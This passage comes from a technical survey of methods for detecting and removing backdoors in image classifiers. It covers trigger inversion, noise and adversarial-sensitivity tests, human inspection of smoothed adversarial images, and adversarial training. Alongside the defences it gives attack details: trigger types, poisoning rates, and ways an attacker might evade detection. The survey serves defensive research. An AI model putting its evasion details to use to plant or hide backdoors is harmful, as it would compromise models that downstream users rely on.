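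The search also takes longer when a network has more classes, because it is run once for each class. At 14.6 seconds per class, searching the network with 1,283 faces took 5.2 hours, and a full analysis of the TrojanNN networks, with 2,622 classes, could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the classes settles after about ten steps, so they ran the full search only on the 100 most suspicious classes, plus 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the time for the 1,283-face network from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

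### Searching pairs of classes

Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on every class, but an attacker may train the trigger on only one. If a pattern turns cars into trucks and has no effect on horses, any mask that turns everything into a truck may have to be large. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, searched every ordered pair of classes separately. For a source class s and a target class t, they looked for the smallest v such that

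f(x + v) = t for at least 80% of the clean images x from s

The search starts at v = 0, follows the gradient that raises the average probability of class t, and stops when 80% of the images have changed class.

Ten classes give 90 pairs. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each perturbation's length, so that a suspiciously short perturbation becomes a large number r. A backdoor with one target can affect at most nine pairs, so they set aside the nine largest values and fit a statistical distribution to the other 81. The fit takes into account that all 81 lie below a cutoff. If G(r) is the fitted probability that a clean pair has a value of at most r, the chance that the largest of 90 clean values would reach the observed maximum is

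p = 1 − G(r_max)⁹⁰

Xiang and colleagues report a backdoor if p is below 0.05. This requires G(r_max) to exceed 0.9994, a level that a single clean pair would reach less than once in about 1,750 cases. Unlike the median rule, the test becomes stricter as the number of comparisons grows. They set aside the nine largest values before fitting the distribution. When they fitted it to all 90, they detected only about half of the backdoors, because the planted pairs made large values look normal.

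They tested this on groups of 25 CIFAR-10 networks with triggers too faint to notice. One trigger slightly altered four pixels, and the other brightened every second pixel in a chessboard pattern. The table gives the share of networks that each method classified correctly. One of the methods is a version of the pair search that perturbs an internal layer.

| Networks | Pair search | Pair search, internal layer | Neural Cleanse |
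|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 92% | 88% | 36% |
| Chessboard, one source class | 92% | 100% | 16% |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean | 100% | 100% | 84% |

The pair search also had to identify a correct source class, which Neural Cleanse did not; it only had to identify the target. However, a competitor had set up Neural Cleanse for this comparison, with a fixed λ and a goal of misclassifying 80% of images instead of 99%. Other settings raised its detection rate for the single-source chessboard to as much as 64%, but caused more false alarms.

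The recovered change can be much smaller than the trigger. In another 25 networks, the chessboard had an L2 length of 1.2, close to the average of 1.24 that clean pairs needed, so the planted trigger itself would not have stood out. The search instead returned chessboards with an average length of 0.10, and the test detected all 25 backdoors. Training on a strong trigger had evidently made the networks sensitive to a faint version of it.

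Similar classes can cause false alarms. If a network already mistakes 20% of its cats for dogs, a perturbation has to convert only another 60% of them to reach a goal of 80%. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating the length of a perturbation that would have produced the existing confusion, then adding it to the length of the perturbation they found. The correction doesn't help when two classes lie close together but the network reliably tells them apart, and they leave this case open.

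Searching pairs takes the same total computation as Neural Cleanse for the same number of steps, because each search uses images from only one class. In practice, the pair search took 698 seconds per network and Neural Cleanse took 912. Ten clean images per class were enough to detect more than 80% of the four-pixel backdoors.

### Perturbing an internal layer

Adding the same v to every image imitates a trigger that the attacker also applied by addition. A stamped patch replaces pixels instead, so a white square changes a black pixel a great deal and a white pixel not at all. To avoid guessing how the attacker applied the trigger, Xiang and colleagues add v to f₁(x), the output of the network's first convolutional layer, and search for a v that changes the answer. This v only needs to affect the later layers in a similar way to the trigger, without matching the trigger's pixels.

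This version detected 88%, 100% and 100% of the backdoors in the three groups, with no false alarms among the 25 clean networks. It also detected a trigger that multiplied the brightness of every second pixel by 1.02, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The original search could also handle multiplication, but only the internal version worked on stamped patches. Xiang and colleagues suggest also using it for text, where one can't add a small amount to a word. They developed their method for inconspicuous triggers and leave visible objects, such as a pair of glasses on a face, to a separate method.

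### Starting from a universal perturbation

A search by gradient descent can end in a local optimum, a mask that no small adjustment improves even though a much smaller mask exists. It may also settle on a real feature of the class, such as an airplane's wings. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the random starting point. In one of their examples, Neural Cleanse hardly changed its starting pattern, although its objective allows both the pattern and the mask to vary.

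One detection method starts from a universal adversarial perturbation, computed with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm but modified to target the class being tested. The algorithm uses a few hundred clean images and stops when the network assigns about 60% of them, once perturbed, to that class. A second stage splits the perturbation into a mask and a pattern and refines both for 500 steps, using a loss that also rewards similarity between the altered image and the original.

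Xu and colleagues expect these perturbations to be smaller in backdoored networks because a single change can use the backdoor's shortcut on images of every class. In one backdoored network, the mask recovered for the target class had a size of 4.49, while the masks for the other nine classes averaged 53.76.

Their main experiments covered 240 networks, of which 175 had a backdoor:

| Networks | Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | Universal Soldier |
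|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BadNets patch | 93 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, EfficientNet | BadNets patch | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Latent Backdoor patch | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Input-Aware | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

These add up to 148 backdoors for Neural Cleanse and 171 for Universal Soldier. Neither method raised a false alarm on the 65 clean networks. The paper's conclusion instead gives 157 of 160 for Universal Soldier, which would fit if it left out one group of 15 in which the method found 14.

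Most of the improvement comes from the Input-Aware attack, which uses a different trigger for each image. This result is hard to interpret because the average size of the recovered mask was only 0.13 for Universal Soldier and 0.0 for Neural Cleanse. A mask of 0.13 replaces about an eighth of one pixel and could hardly change the class of most images unless the pattern's values were far outside the normal range.

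The method needed only 300 images for CIFAR-10, while Neural Cleanse had the whole training set, and it took less than five minutes per class on the ImageNet networks instead of 18 to 25. Xu and colleagues add that one can reuse a universal perturbation for similar networks. That would save time, but the method starts from a universal perturbation because it can reflect a backdoor in the network, and a perturbation computed on one network can't reflect a backdoor that exists only in another.

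Universal Soldier did worse than Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign networks, which weren't among the 240. It found 25 of 30 backdoors, while Neural Cleanse found all 30, and both methods flagged three of 15 clean networks. The 300 images amount to about seven for each of the 43 classes, which Xu and colleagues think is too few.

### Searching without gradients

All of these searches need gradients, so a customer who can only send queries to a model can't use them. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) needs only the model's output probabilities and about 32 clean images. The defender chooses a type of trigger, such as a patch, a faint picture or a warp, and the program searches for the most effective trigger of that type.

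The natural goal would be the attack success rate, but it stays the same until some image changes class, so it gives no credit for small progress. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth score. If d(x) is the probability of the target class on the altered image minus the highest probability of any other class, the score is

average over clean x of 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · d(x)))

With a very large λ, each image counts as 1 or 0, and the score equals the success rate. A smaller λ rewards an image for moving closer to the target class. The paper recommends λ = 0.6, but under its formula the score could then not exceed 0.65, because d(x) is never more than 1. The paper reports scores of up to 99.9%, so the program probably uses a quantity with a wider range than probabilities.

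The search uses simulated annealing. At each step, the program makes a random change to the trigger, such as recoloring a pixel or moving the patch. It keeps every change that raises the score. To escape local optima, it also keeps many changes that lower the score early on, and fewer as the search continues. In theory, annealing finds the best trigger if it runs long enough. The experiments used up to 10,000 steps, which took about a minute per class.

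This approach can handle some triggers that vary with the input. The WaNet attack warps every image by the same rule. The pixel changes differ between images, but the few numbers that define the warp stay fixed, and the program searches for those numbers. The LIRA attack trains a second network to generate different noise for each image. Popovic and colleagues found that models backdoored with LIRA also responded to a single fixed noise pattern, apparently as a side effect of training. Ranking networks by their scores separated clean from backdoored ones perfectly for both attacks.

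A defender with only one model can't rank it against others, so they need a threshold. Popovic and colleagues judge each class by its own score, with 95% as the standard threshold, so planting many targets doesn't hide any of them. That threshold suits WaNet, where backdoored CIFAR-10 networks averaged 99.9% and clean ones 28.8%. For LIRA, backdoored networks averaged only 75.0%, and 59.3% in the hardest case, so a 95% threshold would miss many of them. The threshold has to depend on the type of trigger, since clean networks also averaged up to 48.1% in the search for warps but at most 16.0% in the search for noise.

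Large patches remain a problem because they can cover the object. In the tests on handwritten digits, some planted patches measured 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image. The program could turn one digit into another even in clean networks, and the detection AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.9.

### How the older methods compare

The early detection rates for Neural Cleanse came from attacks it was well suited to detect. Popovic and colleagues compare it with their own method, DeBackdoor, on a wider range of attacks, including filters that change the colors of the whole image. The table gives the percentage of backdoored networks each method detected, with Neural Cleanse first. Neither method flagged more than 5% of the clean networks.

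| Trigger and source classes | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 20 ImageNet classes | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all classes | 90 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 100 | 83 / 100 |
| Faint picture, all classes | 70 / 90 | 100 / 98 | 68 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Filter, all classes | 13 / 100 | 51 / 96 | 23 / 100 | 32 / 97 |
| Patch, one class | 7 / 88 | 21 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 23 / 100 |
| Faint picture, one class | 2 / 97 | 33 / 76 | 0 / 100 | 13 / 97 |
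| Filter, one class | 2 / 100 | 4 / 74 | 0 / 100 | 28 / 100 |

Neural Cleanse still detects most backdoors that work on all classes, if the trigger is a patch or a faint picture. It misses most backdoors triggered by filters and nearly all those limited to one class, as Xiang and colleagues had found with fainter patterns. It also detected none of the networks whose trigger was a natural feature of the scene, such as a green meadow behind a ram.

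Popovic and colleagues took most of the older methods' figures from an earlier paper, so the two numbers in a cell may not describe the same networks. Their method had an advantage because its list of trigger types covered every kind of trigger in the table. They compare the method to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a description of it.

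## Judging a model by its response to adversarial attack

Trigger inversion usually requires guessing the kind of trigger. A defender can avoid the guess by measuring how easily perturbations in general fool the model, on the hypothesis that a backdoor makes the model easier to fool. The defender then needs to know how easily they would fool a clean model.

### Learning the difference from labeled models

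Cassandra, the detector that Zhang and colleagues based on this hypothesis, learns the difference from examples. For each model, it computes universal perturbations from clean images, under both an L-infinity and an L2 limit, and aims for a fooling rate of 80% (the share of images that change class). The attack difficulty is

γ = E / S

where E is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels and S is the fooling rate. A perturbation with E = 800 that fools the model on 80% of images has a difficulty of 1,000, and one with E = 450 that fools it on 90% has a difficulty of 500.

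A second network then classifies the model as clean or backdoored. Its inputs are γ and features of both the whole perturbation and the 50 × 50 pixel window where the perturbation is strongest, since a patch trigger might leave a trace there. Cassandra repeats this for ten batches of clean images and averages the probabilities.

The second network must learn from models already labeled as clean or backdoored. Zhang and colleagues used 900 MNIST classifiers, and 200 and 1,000 traffic-sign classifiers from two rounds of TrojAI, a public challenge in backdoor detection. On held-out models from these three sets, Cassandra was right in 94.4%, 92.5% and 92.0% of cases, compared with 76.6%, 67.5% and 74.0% for Neural Cleanse. When trained on MNIST models with one of two trigger patterns and tested on models with the other, Cassandra was at least 90% accurate.

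These results only partly support the hypothesis that backdoored models are easier to fool. On the 200 traffic-sign classifiers, detection accuracy was 85.0% without γ and 92.5% with it, so most of the useful information was in the pattern of the perturbation. The second network can use any difference between its two groups of models, including one that other backdoors don't produce.

### Borrowing the attack from another model

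Fares and Nandakumar (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, replaced the second network with a single score, the sensitivity to adversarial perturbations:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 27% under attack has a sensitivity of 0.7, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. The division adjusts for less accurate models having less accuracy to lose.

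To create the perturbations, the defender trains a reference model on a small clean dataset, which in the experiments was 2% of the original training set, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. The defender runs PGD on the reference model and raises the L-infinity limit until its sensitivity is at least about 0.99. The defender then submits the clean and perturbed images to the suspect model and counts the correct answers. This requires only the predicted labels, so a customer with query access can do it. A reliable result requires at least 100 images.

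A sensitivity above the threshold counts as evidence of a backdoor. Fares and Nandakumar found that a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked, but they report accuracies for the threshold that minimized false alarms. Choosing a threshold this way requires models known to be clean.

The table gives the percentage of models, clean and backdoored, that each method classified correctly, with Attack To Defend first and Cassandra second. Guessing would give 50%.

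| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 94.6 / 94 | 93 / 91 | 96.8 / 99 |
| Blended | 99.6 / 74 | 86.6 / 85 | 97.4 / 97 |
| WaNet | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 57.5 | 100 / 92.5 |
| Input-Aware | 100 / 70 | 95 / 62 | 100 / 50 |
| Label-consistent | not tested | 95 / 85 | 95 / 50 |
| SIG | not tested | 100 / 60 | 95.5 / 50 |
| Invisible, different for each image | not tested | 100 / 55 | 100 / 50 |

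Cassandra was no better than guessing in four of the traffic-sign tests. Fares and Nandakumar say this is because it must be trained on particular attacks, which leaves it unprepared for others.

The reported results may be somewhat optimistic. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate was 6.8% in the tests with patches and blended pictures but zero in the other five. This rate could depend on the attack only if the clean models or the threshold changed between tests, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't adjust the threshold to it. The perfect results for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and Input-Aware on MNIST also conflict with the reported AUCs of 96.9% and 96.3%, because perfect separation means an AUC of 100%.

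The backdoors were also heavily trained. The poisoning rate varied from 5% to 50%, while BadNets had worked on CIFAR-10 with 0.15%.

To explain why the method works, Fares and Nandakumar added the trigger to an image and, separately, attacked the same image. In each case, they identified the 10,000 neurons in the model whose activations changed most. The two sets overlapped more in backdoored models than in clean ones, so the attack seems to work partly through the same neurons as the backdoor.

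This doesn't fully explain the detector. In the overlap experiment, the attack targeted the backdoored model itself, but the detector's perturbations come from a reference model without a backdoor, so PGD can't target the shortcut. The suspect model may be more sensitive for a broader reason, such as having trained on many stamped and relabeled images. Models trained on equally many stamped images with random labels would be a useful control, because they wouldn't consistently link the trigger to a target class.

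### Random noise instead of an attack

*Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and uses no reference model. Its titration score is the share of noisy inputs for which the model gives some class a probability above a threshold such as 0.95.

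Random noise is a very inefficient attack. If g is the gradient of a logit with respect to n pixel values, noise with standard deviation σ has an L2 length of about σ√n but typically changes the logit by only σ‖g‖. A perturbation of the same length in the direction of g would change it by σ√n‖g‖, which is √n times as much, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Weak noise also doesn't favor any class, because its average effect on each logit is zero. But Erichson and colleagues found that as the noise became strong, the predictions of a backdoored network moved toward the target class, while those of a clean network hardly changed.

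The table gives the scores for networks with a 3 × 3 patch trigger.

| Network | Noise σ | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% |

The test takes less than two seconds. Erichson and colleagues chose the noise level σ for each type of network by looking for one at which known clean and backdoored networks differed. The table also compares the backdoored networks with only one clean network of each type. The scores show that a suitable noise level exists, but they don't measure how often a rule fixed in advance would raise a false alarm.

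Images of pure noise gave nearly the same scores as noisy photographs, so the defender needs no data, and the score has little to do with the margins of clean images. It measures how confidently the network classifies inputs unlike anything in its training set, many of which a backdoored network may assign to the backdoor's target class.

An experiment by Erichson and colleagues helps rule out relabeled training images as the sole cause. They kept the number of poisoned images the same but made the trigger fainter. Once the trigger was too faint for the network to learn the backdoor, the titration score fell.

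### Which backdoors noise is guaranteed to reveal

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, also used noise, but they kept it local to real images and proved that their test must detect certain backdoors. The defender picks one image from each of K classes, chosen so that the model classifies it correctly, and makes 1,024 noisy copies of each. Let p(x) be the list of the shares of copies of x that the model assigns to each class. The local dominant probability is

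the largest entry of [ p(x₁) + … + p(x_K) ] / K

If a model has four classes and noise never changes its predictions, each class gets a quarter of the total, so the local dominant probability is 0.25. If a backdoor targets class 4 and noise moves 40% of the copies from each of the other classes into class 4, the value rises to (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

To set the threshold, the defender uses a small clean dataset to train up to 100 clean "shadow models" with the same architecture as the suspect model. The test flags the suspect if its value is higher than about 95% of the shadow models' values. The defender can also exclude some of the highest shadow values as outliers before making this comparison.

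The guarantee depends on two properties of the trigger. Let Δ be the largest L2 change that the trigger makes to any of the K images. Let π be the trigger's resistance to noise: after adding both the trigger and noise to any of these images, the model gives the target class with probability at least π. If s is the threshold, the test is certain to detect the backdoor when

Δ < σ · [ Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s) ]

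where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof relies on overlap between two clouds of noise, one around a clean image and one around its triggered version. If the trigger is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap a good deal, and a model that gives the target class almost everywhere in one must often give it in the other. The probability of the target class around the clean image is therefore at least

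Φ( Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ )

Suppose that σ = 1, π = 0.95 and s = 0.4. With a trigger of length 0.75, the local dominant probability is at least 0.81, well above the threshold. The guarantee covers triggers up to length 1.90, but not the black-and-white corner square, which can have a length of 5.2.

The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker trained the model or applied the trigger, but it covers only backdoors with one trigger and one target class. Checking whether it holds also requires knowing the trigger, because Δ and π depend on the trigger. A defender can therefore use the guarantee to learn which attacks the test is guaranteed to detect, but not to certify that a particular model is clean.

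Xiang and colleagues evaluated the test on random triggers of length at most 0.75. At the best settings for each dataset, it detected 100% of the backdoors in traffic-sign networks, 100% on SVHN, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The guarantee covered 98%, 84%, 98% and 40%, respectively. The gap between detection and the guarantee was wider for small BadNets patches, which make larger changes to the pixels. With a fifth of the shadow values set aside, the test detected 90%, 95% and 75% on the first three datasets, but the guarantee covered only 15%, 65% and 25%.

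If there are many shadow models and they tend to have higher values than properly trained clean models, the false-alarm rate is at most about 5%. Setting aside a fifth of the values raises this limit to 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2). With that setting, the test flagged 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks and none of the clean networks for the other two datasets.

### Making the trigger visible

A defender can also look at the adversarial images. On an ordinary network they usually look like noise, even if the network has a backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, began by making the suspect classifier more robust without retraining it. They used denoised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, uses a separate network to remove the noise from each copy, and returns the class that the classifier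 chooses most often.

Small changes scattered over many pixels have little effect on this combined classifier, because the added noise swamps them. The attack also follows a gradient averaged over 16 noisy copies, so pixel-level effects that differ between copies tend to cancel out. This leaves larger, coherent changes, like those in the readable adversarial images of adversarially trained networks. In a backdoored classifier, adding a patch of the trigger's color is an especially effective change of this kind.

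Sun and colleagues allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of 20 or 60, much larger than in ordinary attacks. A person then looks for dense, distinctive patches of color in the resulting images. To test for a trigger, they can add a cropped patch, or a plain square in one of its colors, to other images.

In each of six ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes, the best patch found in this way worked more often than the attacker's trigger. In one five-class BadNets classifier, the patch succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's trigger. Patches cropped at random from the same images succeeded 8% to 20% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that a backdoor is never really secret, because anyone with access to the model can find another trigger that works.

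The ImageNet results may overstate how easy this is. Two of the three attacks trained only the last layer of a pretrained network on the poisoned data, so the backdoor had to use features the network already had, which many other patches may also activate. But the method also worked on TrojAI classifiers whose triggers Sun and colleagues didn't know. For 20 classifiers from each of four rounds, the average success rate fell from 98.8% in the easiest round to 82.2% in the hardest.

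There is no fixed rule for which patches to choose, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their own experience may have influenced the results. They therefore asked 15 people with some knowledge of machine learning to judge 50 TrojAI classifiers after seeing ten labeled examples. The five who used smoothed adversarial images were right 89% of the time, the five who used ordinary adversarial images were right 68% of the time, and the five who used saliency maps did little better than chance, at 52%. The groups were small, but participants could check their judgments with the patches. Patches made from smoothed images changed the answer on 97% of images in backdoored classifiers and 6% in clean ones.

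Sun and colleagues see human judgment as an advantage, since an attacker could design a trigger to fool an automatic search for suspicious patches. But people can miss triggers too, and a black-and-white one left no obvious patch of color in photographs of pandas. Sun and colleagues found a substitute that worked 88.6% of the time, but only after they increased the perturbation to a length of 100. The method is limited to patches and doesn't apply directly to filters, warps or blended pictures.

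### What else makes a model easy to fool?

Differences in training can produce the same signs as a backdoor. Erichson and colleagues found that a clean ResNet-18 was sensitive to noise early in training and became less so later. Xiang and colleagues' clean shadow models had higher local dominant probabilities than clean models trained on more data. Too much training can have a similar effect. Nakkiran's clean network became easy to fool once it had fitted wrong labels. A supplier who trains a model carelessly could therefore trigger a false alarm.

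Class imbalance is another possible cause, because dirty-label poisoning adds images to the target class. Xiang and colleagues tested this on SVHN by training 20 clean networks with 3,000 images per class and another 20 with 4,400 extra images in one class. The average local dominant probabilities were 0.445 and 0.429, a difference that chance can easily explain. Imbalance of this size therefore doesn't account for their results, though it might affect the other scores.

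Architecture affects the titration score. On CIFAR-100, Erichson and colleagues used a noise level of 6 for one architecture and 100 for another, so a defender can't use the same setting for both. Xiang and colleagues control for architecture through their shadow models, but the defender has to know which architecture to copy.

Fares and Nandakumar tried every combination of three architectures for the reference and suspect models. Accuracy ranged from 92.8% to 100%, so the two models don't need to share an architecture. All three architectures were convolutional, however, and separate results for each combination don't show that one threshold would work for a collection of models with different architectures. Zhang and colleagues claim that Cassandra doesn't depend on architecture, but their training and test models came from the same few architectures. A test on an architecture that none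 of the training models used would be better evidence.

Backdoored models were more sensitive than comparable clean ones in most of these experiments, but sensitivity to one kind of perturbation doesn't imply sensitivity to another. Fares and Nandakumar detected every WaNet model in their tests, while Xiang and colleagues say their method can't detect WaNet because noise disrupts WaNet's subtle warp. The experiments also mostly compared models trained in similar ways, but a defender who downloads a single model may not know how the supplier trained it or how sensitive a clean version would have been.

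An attacker who expects such a test can also try to make the backdoored model robust. When Fares and Nandakumar added an adversarial training term to the attacker's objective, the attack success rate fell substantially. They attribute the drop to a conflict between training the model to change its output when the trigger is present and training it to keep its output under perturbation. The conflict should be weaker for a patch trigger, which can change a few pixels by far more than the small L-infinity limit usually used in adversarial training.

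## Backdoors in adversarially trained models

Adversarial training removes some backdoors and strengthens others, even though a trigger is a change to the input, which a robust network might be expected to ignore. The outcome depends on the trigger, how the attacker labels the poisoned images, and which perturbations the trainer uses. Adversarial training also changes a network's representations, so a detector that works on ordinary networks may fail on robust ones.

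### Stronger backdoors in more robust networks

Weng and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They used a clean-label attack with a pattern in the bottom-right corner of the image, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. They poisoned 5% of the training images, which on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 of the 5,000 images in the target class.

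| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial | Backdoor success, ordinary | Backdoor success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training also made much weaker attacks more successful. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate from 15.2% to 88.9% when 1% of the images were poisoned, and from 31.1% to 69.8% when the trigger was a single pixel. Interval bound propagation is a training method that makes it possible to prove, for many inputs, that small changes can't alter the answer. It also raised backdoor success, from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST.

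Two of Weng and colleagues' results don't fit well with the trade-off they describe between adversarial and backdoor robustness. Both involve denoising layers, which smooth the activations inside a network. On CIFAR-10, adding these layers without adversarial training raised backdoor success to 99.6% without improving accuracy under PGD, which stayed at 0%. On MNIST, combining them with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under PGD but raised backdoor success little above the ordinary network's rate, to 20.8%.

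### Why a robust network learns the trigger

Weng and colleagues compared saliency maps to explain the increase and found that the robust network relied more on features that people recognize. They argue that a trigger is a strong feature, deliberately correlated with the target class, so a network that relies more on robust features will tend to learn it.

This is plausible because adversarial training could change a pixel value by only about 3% as much as a black-and-white square can, which barely weakens the trigger but can overwhelm fragile natural features. In a clean-label attack, the model then has fewer features other than the trigger to rely on. Turner and colleagues had deliberately created the same effect by perturbing their bird images.

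Whether adversarial training strengthens a trigger probably depends on the trigger's size as the training attack measures it, not on whether a person can see it. One trigger set the blue values in a small region to zero. Weng and colleagues describe it as non-robust because people hardly notice it, yet adversarial training raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This result seems to contradict the explanation, but removing a strong blue value is a large change under the L-infinity norm, even if it looks faint.

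The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of Weng and colleagues' paper proposed a narrower reading, in which robust models more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the class because they use different features from ordinary models. This reading doesn't imply that robust models are more vulnerable to backdoors in general.

Dirty-label attacks offer a way to compare the two readings, because their triggers appear on images from outside the target class. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models*, Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) planted such backdoors in ordinary and robust networks. The average success rate was 75.9% in the ordinary networks and 67.8% in the robust ones. About four-fifths of this difference came from one faint trigger on CIFAR-10, whose success rate was 99.0% in ordinary networks and 21.1% in robust ones. Visible patches worked almost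 equally well in both, at 99.4% and 96.4%.

These results support the narrower reading. When the label contradicts the image, even an ordinary network has to use the trigger to fit the label, so adversarial training can't make the network rely on the trigger much more.

### Training against the right perturbation

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the perturbations used in training. Besides the usual L-infinity and L2 attacks, they used a spatial attack, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The table compares two of these attacks with random perturbations of the same kind on CIFAR-10.

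| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 patch | Spatial attack | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| 3 × 3 patch | Random movement | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | L-infinity attack, limit 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the spatial attack works on patches because it distorts their pattern. The spatial attack did not work well on blended pictures, which the L-infinity attack can cancel directly. For example, if a trigger picture replaces a tenth of each pixel's color, it changes the value by 8 wherever the trigger and the original picture differ by 80. An L-infinity attack with a limit of 8 can fully undo that change.

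L-infinity adversarial training made models more vulnerable to patch backdoors until the perturbation limit became very large. At 12/255, the backdoor still worked every time, and clean accuracy had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255, the backdoor almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell by another ten percentage points.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding of a trade-off was incomplete because it overlooked the size of the perturbation. However, Weng and colleagues had also tested a perturbation limit of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, reported in their supplement, and the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, while Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5%, which may explain the difference. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that adversarial training suppresses patch backdoors better when fewer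 images carry the trigger. The experiments by Weng and Gao also used different networks and trigger patterns, so the poisoning rate may not fully explain their different results.

A trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a perturbation to match it. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the spatial attack with an L-infinity attack limited to 2/255. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the combination lowered the average backdoor success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 57%, and a blended noise pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

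The trainer also cannot assume that adversarial training removes every faint trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training did not reduce the success of a trigger made from a universal perturbation in any of three CIFAR-10 networks.

### Removing the most robust images first

Zhao and Wressnegger use a different combination, which exploits the strength of patch triggers. In an ordinary backdoored network, a small perturbation changes the answer on most clean images, but a patch holds its image in the target class. The images that resist the perturbation are therefore suspicious. Their method has three stages:

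1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data for 20 passes.
2. Attack every training image with a limit of 2/255, and discard the images whose loss stays low.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the rest, with a limit of 8/255.

The second stage chooses the cutoff from the distribution of losses, so the defender needs neither clean images nor an estimate of the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, this stage reduced the share carrying a BadNets patch to 0.13%. Images with a blended picture were as easy to perturb as clean ones, so their share stayed at 10% and the third stage has to deal with them.

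Adversarial training alone dealt with only one of the two kinds. It reduced the success rates of blended pictures, WaNet and SSBA to between 3% and 8%, but patches and the Input-Aware trigger still succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. The full method reduced the average success rate over all seven attacks to 3.0%, compared with 59.2% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 82.9% and 83.4% respectively.

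The last stage, adversarial training, matters even when the filter seems to have worked. After filtering, only 0.32% of the images carried the Input-Aware trigger, but the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time on a network trained normally on the filtered images. Adversarial training on the same images reduced the success rate to 6.9%.

The filter also discards harmless images. On unpoisoned traffic signs, it removed half of the training set, although clean accuracy fell by less than two points. A more serious weakness is that Zhao and Wressnegger did not test an attacker who knew the method. Such an attacker would want a trigger fragile enough to pass the filter but strong enough to survive adversarial training. The universal-perturbation trigger already survives adversarial training, so it would be a natural test.

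### How AEGIS looks for an extra cluster

These defenses require control over training. Soremekun and colleagues consider a customer who sends clean data to another company and gets back a robust model. The customer has the clean data and the model's weights, but not any poisoned images the company may have added.

Their detector, AEGIS, relies on a premise about how robust models represent a class. If the training images of the class form one group, the model learns one cluster of features for it. If an attacker adds stamped pictures of other objects and labels them "sneaker", the class contains two groups, and the model should learn a cluster for each. AEGIS looks for the additional cluster by generating images from the model. For each class, it takes these steps:

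1. Start with 500 random training images, from any class, and change their pixels by gradient descent to make the model as confident as possible that they belong to the class being tested.
2. Record the last hidden layer's representations of these generated images and of real training images from the class.
3. Reduce the representations to a map of two or three dimensions with t-SNE, a program that tries to keep close neighbors close together.
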